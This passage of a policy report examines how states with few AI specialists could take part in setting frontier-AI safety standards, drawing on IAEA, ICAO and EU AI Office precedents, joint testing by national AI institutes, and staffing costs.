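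*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits UK AISI's free tool, Inspect, with sharing the capacity to evaluate models across countries. But it calls the international network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. That may be an overstatement. The South Korean director told Yoo in October 2025 that cooperation in the network was still strong, and in February 2026 the network published areas of agreement on automated evaluations. The Japanese institute still listed the United States as a participant in July.

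States without testers may not all follow the same ally. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about a threshold, many delegates would have to choose between two sets of results they could not check. They would then be voting for the country they trusted, which would not help the committee learn which results were right. A few capable testers from states outside both camps could help a great deal by repeating the disputed test.

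### Unequal members in aviation and nuclear safety

The IAEA and ICAO have worked for decades with members whose expertise is very unequal. Nine states follow the IAEA's transport committee only through corresponding members, and a frontier AI committee could offer the same arrangement to states with only one or two specialists. Most states have no one on ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, yet aviation standards are not generally considered unsound for that reason.

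Applying the standards is where the weaker states have had trouble. ICAO has audited how states oversee aviation safety since 1999. The auditors work through several hundred questions, and each state gets a score for what ICAO calls effective implementation:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies the auditors on 450 of 600 applicable questions about its aviation oversight scores 75 per cent. In recent years the world average has been around 70 per cent, with some states close to 100 and others below 30. The questions cover eight elements of oversight, including qualified technical staff. States have generally scored better on having aviation laws than on having people qualified to enforce them.

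Thailand shows what a low standard of oversight can mean. It had belonged to ICAO for nearly 70 years when auditors visited in January 2015 and found that its regulator had not properly certified airlines flying abroad. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO published a warning about the country. Thailand set up a new regulator and brought in specialists from the international arm of Britain's aviation authority to help recertify the airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

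Thailand had a standard but lacked the people to apply it. Fixing that took more than two years and foreign help, even though the industry had plenty of retired inspectors to hire. A state with the same problem in frontier AI would have far fewer people to hire.

The audits are useful to the states that fail them, and they also show a committee which standards many countries cannot apply. They give other governments a reason to act. A frontier AI body could ask each state for evidence that its own staff, or experts it can call on, have repeated part of a developer's test. That would be more informative than asking whether the state has an AI law or an institute.

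### Whether a few expert states would be enough

There is a good case that experts from a minority of states would be enough. A handful of specialists can write a standard, and a dozen more from different countries can probably find most of its faults. Waiting until 62 states had their own testers would leave the committee without a standard for years. Most states also have no frontier developer to supervise. In an ICAO-style system, the United States would check OpenAI and Anthropic, and a country that only used their models would mainly need to know whether the American checks had met the agreed standard.

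The United States and China have the most frontier developers, and both governments want their companies to win. If only those two could judge a threshold, the rest of the committee would have no way to tell a technical objection from a commercial one. States that have an institute but no frontier developer are therefore unusually important. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, France, India and Australia could together supply 32 people, four each, if their institutes grew strong enough, and they have less to gain from a lenient rule. They are not neutral, since most are American allies and several want leading AI companies of their own. But other states would find it much easier to trust a standard that British, Indian and Singaporean testers had separately checked.

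Other governments would still have to explain the standard to their own parliaments and companies. Officials who cannot explain why the threshold was set at its current level will struggle to defend it when a developer threatens to withdraw its product. They may also apply it badly, for instance by accepting a test that a developer ran without the tools its customers use.

States without AI developers also cannot leave all enforcement to the countries that have them. A small company anywhere can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and sell the result to customers at home. The American regulator would have no authority over that company, and the local regulator might never have tested a model. This problem has seldom arisen with nuclear reactors, because a state knows whether it has one.

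## Shared international staff in place of national experts

A country whose regulator has never tested a model could ask a technical secretariat, the permanent expert staff of an international body, to do the testing. These staff work for the international body and not for a member state. One team of fifty good testers would cost far less than separate teams in 62 countries. Experience in nuclear power, aviation and the EU suggests that shared staff can do most of the drafting and testing for a committee. But a few members still need their own experts to catch the shared staff's mistakes.

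### The IAEA's staff and the experts it borrows

The IAEA's secretariat has about 2,560 employees from over 125 countries, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021). Only one of its six departments deals with nuclear safety and security, and that department gets roughly a tenth of the regular budget. Member states fund the regular budget according to their means, and the United States pays about a quarter of it.

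The agency's staff help states that have few experts. Officers prepare drafts and answer comments on them. Laboratories near Vienna and in Monaco analyse samples and check the radiation doses that hospitals give patients. The agency also runs training courses and sends review teams to power plants and national regulators.

Much of the IAEA's expertise still comes from member states. In a recruitment brochure, the IAEA (2015) explained that its staff serve as experts and also organise the work of experts whom countries nominate. Most people on a review team work for another country's regulator or power plant. National laboratories, rather than the agency's own, run the large reactor safety experiments. A frontier AI secretariat modelled on the IAEA would therefore have trouble if its members had few experts to lend.

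The IAEA also uses what it calls cost-free experts, whose governments or employers pay for them while they work in Vienna. Regular staff owe allegiance only to the agency and may not take instructions from any government. Cost-free experts also work under the agency's direction, but they usually expect to return to the government or employer that is paying for them.

In frontier AI, the states most able to lend experts would be those with good institutes, such as Britain. Poorer states would get free help, but from people whose governments already had the most influence over the draft. Developers might also offer to lend staff, who could help with drafting. But a secretariat that relied on them to check the draft would have the same conflict of interest as a government that did so.

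Regular professional staff at the IAEA usually start on three-year contracts and normally leave within seven years. Similar terms would suit frontier AI fairly well, because seven years is long enough to take several standards from proposal to publication, and turnover would bring in people who had recently worked on new models.

### Shared aviation regulators

ICAO's secretariat is smaller, with several hundred staff in Montreal and seven regional offices. Member states fund its regular budget of somewhat over C$100 million a year. The staff support the Air Navigation Commission and its panels, and audit states with the help of auditors lent by member states, but they do not certify aircraft.

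Regional bodies do more of a national regulator's work. Dominica shares an aviation authority with five other Caribbean states. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office in Vanuatu provides inspectors for small island states that have too little work for inspectors of their own. A few inspectors can cover several countries this way, though each state remains legally responsible for aviation safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the strongest precedent for pooling experts. It has around 800 staff, certifies aircraft designs for 31 countries, and gets most of its money from industry fees. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the American FAA did. It then did its own review instead of accepting the FAA's, and cleared the aircraft about two months after the FAA had. EASA added extra conditions, including one that let pilots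 switch off a false stall warning that might distract them.

EASA had the leverage to disagree with the FAA because airlines need the European market. It could also find engineers who understood airliners, because Airbus builds them in Europe. A European AI regulator has similar leverage, but it can draw on far fewer people who have built a frontier model.

Governments can also share equipment without sharing a regulator. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) organises joint research in which one country's laboratory typically runs an experiment and the participating countries share the costs and data. The NEA had 33 member countries in 2020, with about 82 per cent of the world's nuclear generating capacity, according to the NRC's *International Organizations*. The NRC values this work because it expands its own research programme cheaply. The NRC already has analysts who can use the data,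 so this is evidence that pooling helps national experts but doesn't show that it can replace them.

### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest existing example of shared international staff in AI. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the EU's 27 member states, most of which have no institute that tests frontier models.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Other reports from the summer give slightly lower figures for the safety unit, with 36 people in Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači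 kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

| Staff counted | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| Whole office, as planned | May 2024 | More than 140 |
| Whole office | Autumn 2025 | More than 125 |
| Whole office | 2026 | More than 140 |
| AI safety unit | 2026 | 36 to just over 40 |
| Safety and compliance units together | August 2026 | 71 |
| Both units, if all planned hiring succeeds | End of 2027 | About 111 |

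The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, so it appears to have reached its planned size about two years late. The figure of 71 comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, which may refer to largely the same expansion as the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027. Adding those posts to the 71 would give about 111, still well short of the 200 that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted for the two units.

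Forty people would still be a large team for most governments. If each of the 27 states tried to hire four people who could judge a draft, they would need 108 in total, and the smaller states would probably fail. The AI Office gives Malta and Latvia a share in a technical team that neither is likely to build alone.

### Hiring for the AI Office

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists 40 planned posts, all of which depend on the 2027 budget. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a general selection test. The technology specialists would design and run model evaluations, but the posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff.

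These terms compete poorly with a developer's offer. Advertised salaries in 2025 ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, though EU staff pay little tax. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Political pressure to balance nationalities slowed hiring further.

The office has still attracted some good people. Transformer names researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. But at least two staff members left for UK AISI in 2025, and the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as a European official, but no direct experience in AI safety. He may still manage the unit well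 if enough of his staff know the subject.

The AI Office also buys expertise. In 2025 it put about €9 million of technical assistance out to tender, mostly for evaluating particular risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for an American specialist, that would pay for about 30 years of one person's work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on how to judge whether outside evaluators are qualified and independent. The office will need staff who can make that judgement, because contractors should not assess themselves.

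### Whether the AI Office can challenge developers

There is little public evidence so far on whether the office can find faults in frontier models that their developers missed. It has legal powers to obtain information and evaluate models, and Delescluse said early in 2026 that it was already talking to most frontier developers. But it does not appear to have published any such fault, while UK AISI's testers have found them many times. The office has had full enforcement powers only since August 2026, so a lack of published cases by the end of that year does not prove that it cannot find any.

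The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a limit in the AI Act that better staff would not remove. The act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how it could be enforced in this case, according to a New York Times analysis summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Virkkunen told Reuters in October that the act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Report. She may be right about models on the European market, but the claim is less convincing for models that a developer is still testing.

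Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office also depends on definitions that developers helped to set. Developers decide what they mean by "safe", which results count as conclusive, and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public list of these choices so that officials can compare them across companies. Compiling this list would be useful work for a secretariat, and it needs less secret information than testing does. Officials would still need experienced testers to judge which choice was best.

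Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier developers. These teams would resemble the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted, but they would be public and shared by the 27 EU governments. They would give those governments much better knowledge of unreleased models, provided the companies agreed to admit them or the law required it.

### Joint testing by ten institutes

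Governments can pool expertise more loosely by having their own institutes test models together. The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which took that name in late 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026).

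The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, members tested the same model with two sets of software, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The network reported that members then compared their methods, fixed faults in the code and discussed how differences in method affected the results. Two honest laboratories can get different scores from the same model, so a committee that wanted states to accept each other's tests would need to do the same work.

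The second exercise, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. For the language tests, members gave two open-weight models translated prompts in ten languages to check how well the models' safeguards held up and whether an AI model could grade the answers as reliably as people. Both the safeguards' performance and the AI grader's reliability varied by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) presents the result as a start on a common approach and describes its findings as only indicative.

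In such a test, a Kenyan tester who speaks Swahili can find mistakes that a larger British team would miss. Networks are good at using this kind of knowledge, while a secretariat would have to hire speakers of each language.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. In Singapore's part, the testers used two models as agents and two others as judges, in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that people then reviewed the agents' behaviour with access to the AI judges' verdicts. This may have made the human and AI verdicts agree more than if people had judged first. A standard that allows AI judges should require a comparison in which people judge without seeing the AI verdicts.

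The exercise focused more on methods than on the models' scores, so it was unlikely to challenge a developer. It shows that nine institutes can work on the same test, but two of them led the work, and an institute that can take part in an exercise may not be able to design one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) distinguishes between the two by recording, for each institute in each exercise, whether it had authority over the design and whether it ran the models itself. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and the researchers found no later one.

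The network published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide that covers how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose tests. The guide is good evidence that institutes can draft technical guidance together without a large secretariat. A binding standard would be harder, because the institutes would also have to agree on what result should delay a release. If a member's priorities change, as America's did, its testers can stop taking part.

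### The United Nations panel and proposed agencies

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, over American objections. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel had published its first thematic brief by September.

This gives a small state an independent summary of the evidence, which could help its delegate take part in a committee. It helps much less with judging a draft, because panel members have other jobs and the panel has no laboratory to run a disputed test.

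None of autumn 2026's main proposals for a new international body has a detailed staffing plan. The leaders' call published by the President of the Republic of Finland is for mandatory tests before release and "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access", but it does not specify who would employ the evaluators. The 400 scientists who wrote an open letter in October want a body to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report. A small staff could maintain a register, but investigating the incidents would take specialists and access to developers' records.

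António Guterres asked countries in November to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Staffing any body it created would take longer. The EU's AI Office opened in June 2024, and its safety unit got a permanent head 19 months later. At that pace, an agency founded in November 2027 would get a permanent head of safety in June 2029.

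At the first summit of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, an Iranian official suggested that members could combine Chinese technology with Iranian specialists, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The organisation might well recruit people whom Western governments would not hire. But its staff would be unlikely to get access to unreleased American models, and a rival Western body might have just as little access to unreleased Chinese ones.

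An international laboratory would be a more ambitious form of pooling. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that would cost tens of billions of euros. If such a laboratory trained its own frontier models, it would also train people who knew what goes wrong in a large training run. Governments have almost no other way to get such people except by hiring them from developers. But the laboratory would need some of these people before it could start, and few governments would spend that much just to staff a standards committee.

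### Competing for the same specialists

Hiring experts into a secretariat does not increase the total number of experts. If a secretariat recruited ten testers from UK AISI, poorer states would gain a shared team, but the institute would lose about a tenth of its technical staff. The committee might then have a better draft but fewer national members able to criticise it. Borrowing cost-free experts, whose governments keep paying them, has the same effect while they are away.

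An international body can hire people from nearly anywhere, which gives it one large advantage in recruitment. Citizenship rules keep many specialists out of government jobs. A Brazilian tester living in Toronto might be unable to work for CAISSI or the AI Office, but she could work for a UN agency. A secretariat that recruited such people would increase the number of experts in public service. The AI Office gives up most of this advantage by hiring only EU citizens.

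Tax-free pay helps too, although less than it may seem. A reposted vacancy for IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Officer* offered a tax-free base salary starting at $86,027, plus an adjustment for the cost of living. Suppose the adjustment is 40 per cent, and an ordinary employee loses 40 per cent of her salary to tax:

$86,027 × 1.4 ÷ 0.6 = about $201,000 before tax

That is slightly above the $197,200 ceiling for most American federal salaries, so a secretariat could compete with governments on pay. An engineer paid $500,000 at an AI developer would still earn about two and a half times as much.

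### Access and the host state

If 62 states each needed an access agreement with each of the five American developers that work with CAISI, they would have to negotiate 310 agreements, whereas a shared secretariat would need only five. Developers would also let in fewer outsiders, which would make leaks less likely. An American company that refused to show an unreleased model to 62 delegations might accept six named testers in a secure room.

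But a single refusal would then shut out every member. Britain came close to being shut out in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all access.

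The British government said it was working closely with Washington (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*), and it got the policy of withholding models reversed the following month. AI minister Kanishka Narayan was confident that UK AISI could test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

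Britain is a close ally with perhaps the most respected government testers in the world, and it still had to lobby for access. A UN secretariat with Chinese and Iranian members would have a much weaker case. Still, American developers sometimes cooperate with pooled bodies, as when Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. The safest arrangement for a standards secretariat would be a treaty that obliged states with frontier developers to provide access, but it would be of limited use unless the United States and China joined.

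If they did not, the secretariat could still test open-weight models and released products. Its knowledge would be months behind the frontier. That would be enough to write good rules on test records or scoring, but a weak basis for setting a threshold for the next generation of models.

### Who would check the secretariat

Suppose a secretariat drafts a hacking threshold, tests it on 30 models and sends members a clear report. Most delegates would see no reason to object and would have no way to find flaws in the work. If the testers had left out a common type of attack, 62 states could unanimously approve the threshold without noticing the omission.

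A committee therefore needs some members who know enough to specify its secretariat's work and reject bad results.

They need not all be able to do so. Suppose five states have good testing teams, and each team has an even chance of noticing a serious fault. If they check the draft separately, the chance that at least one notices is:

1 − 0.5⁵ = about 97 per cent

The teams would have to use different methods, because five teams that ran the secretariat's software on the secretariat's questions might all miss the same fault.

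The savings would be large. The figures below are based on a cost of $350,000 per person per year, which is too high for most countries but makes the comparison simple. "Shared testers" means a secretariat with 50 testers.

| Arrangement for 62 states | People | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four experts in every state | 248 | About $87 million |
| Shared testers and one official in every state | 112 | About $39 million |
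| The same, with four experts in each of five states | 127 | About $44 million |

The third arrangement costs about half as much as the first. It needs 70 specialists, plus 57 officials who only have to take part and would be much easier to find. States would also save on testing. A single run on Epoch AI's set of 68 problems can cost about $20,000, so 62 states running it separately could spend about $1.2 million. A secretariat could run it once and give everyone the records, and the five teams could repeat any parts they doubted.

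Shared staff could not do everything for the other 57 states. The secretariat could test a local company's model for them, but each state would need someone who knows when to request a test.
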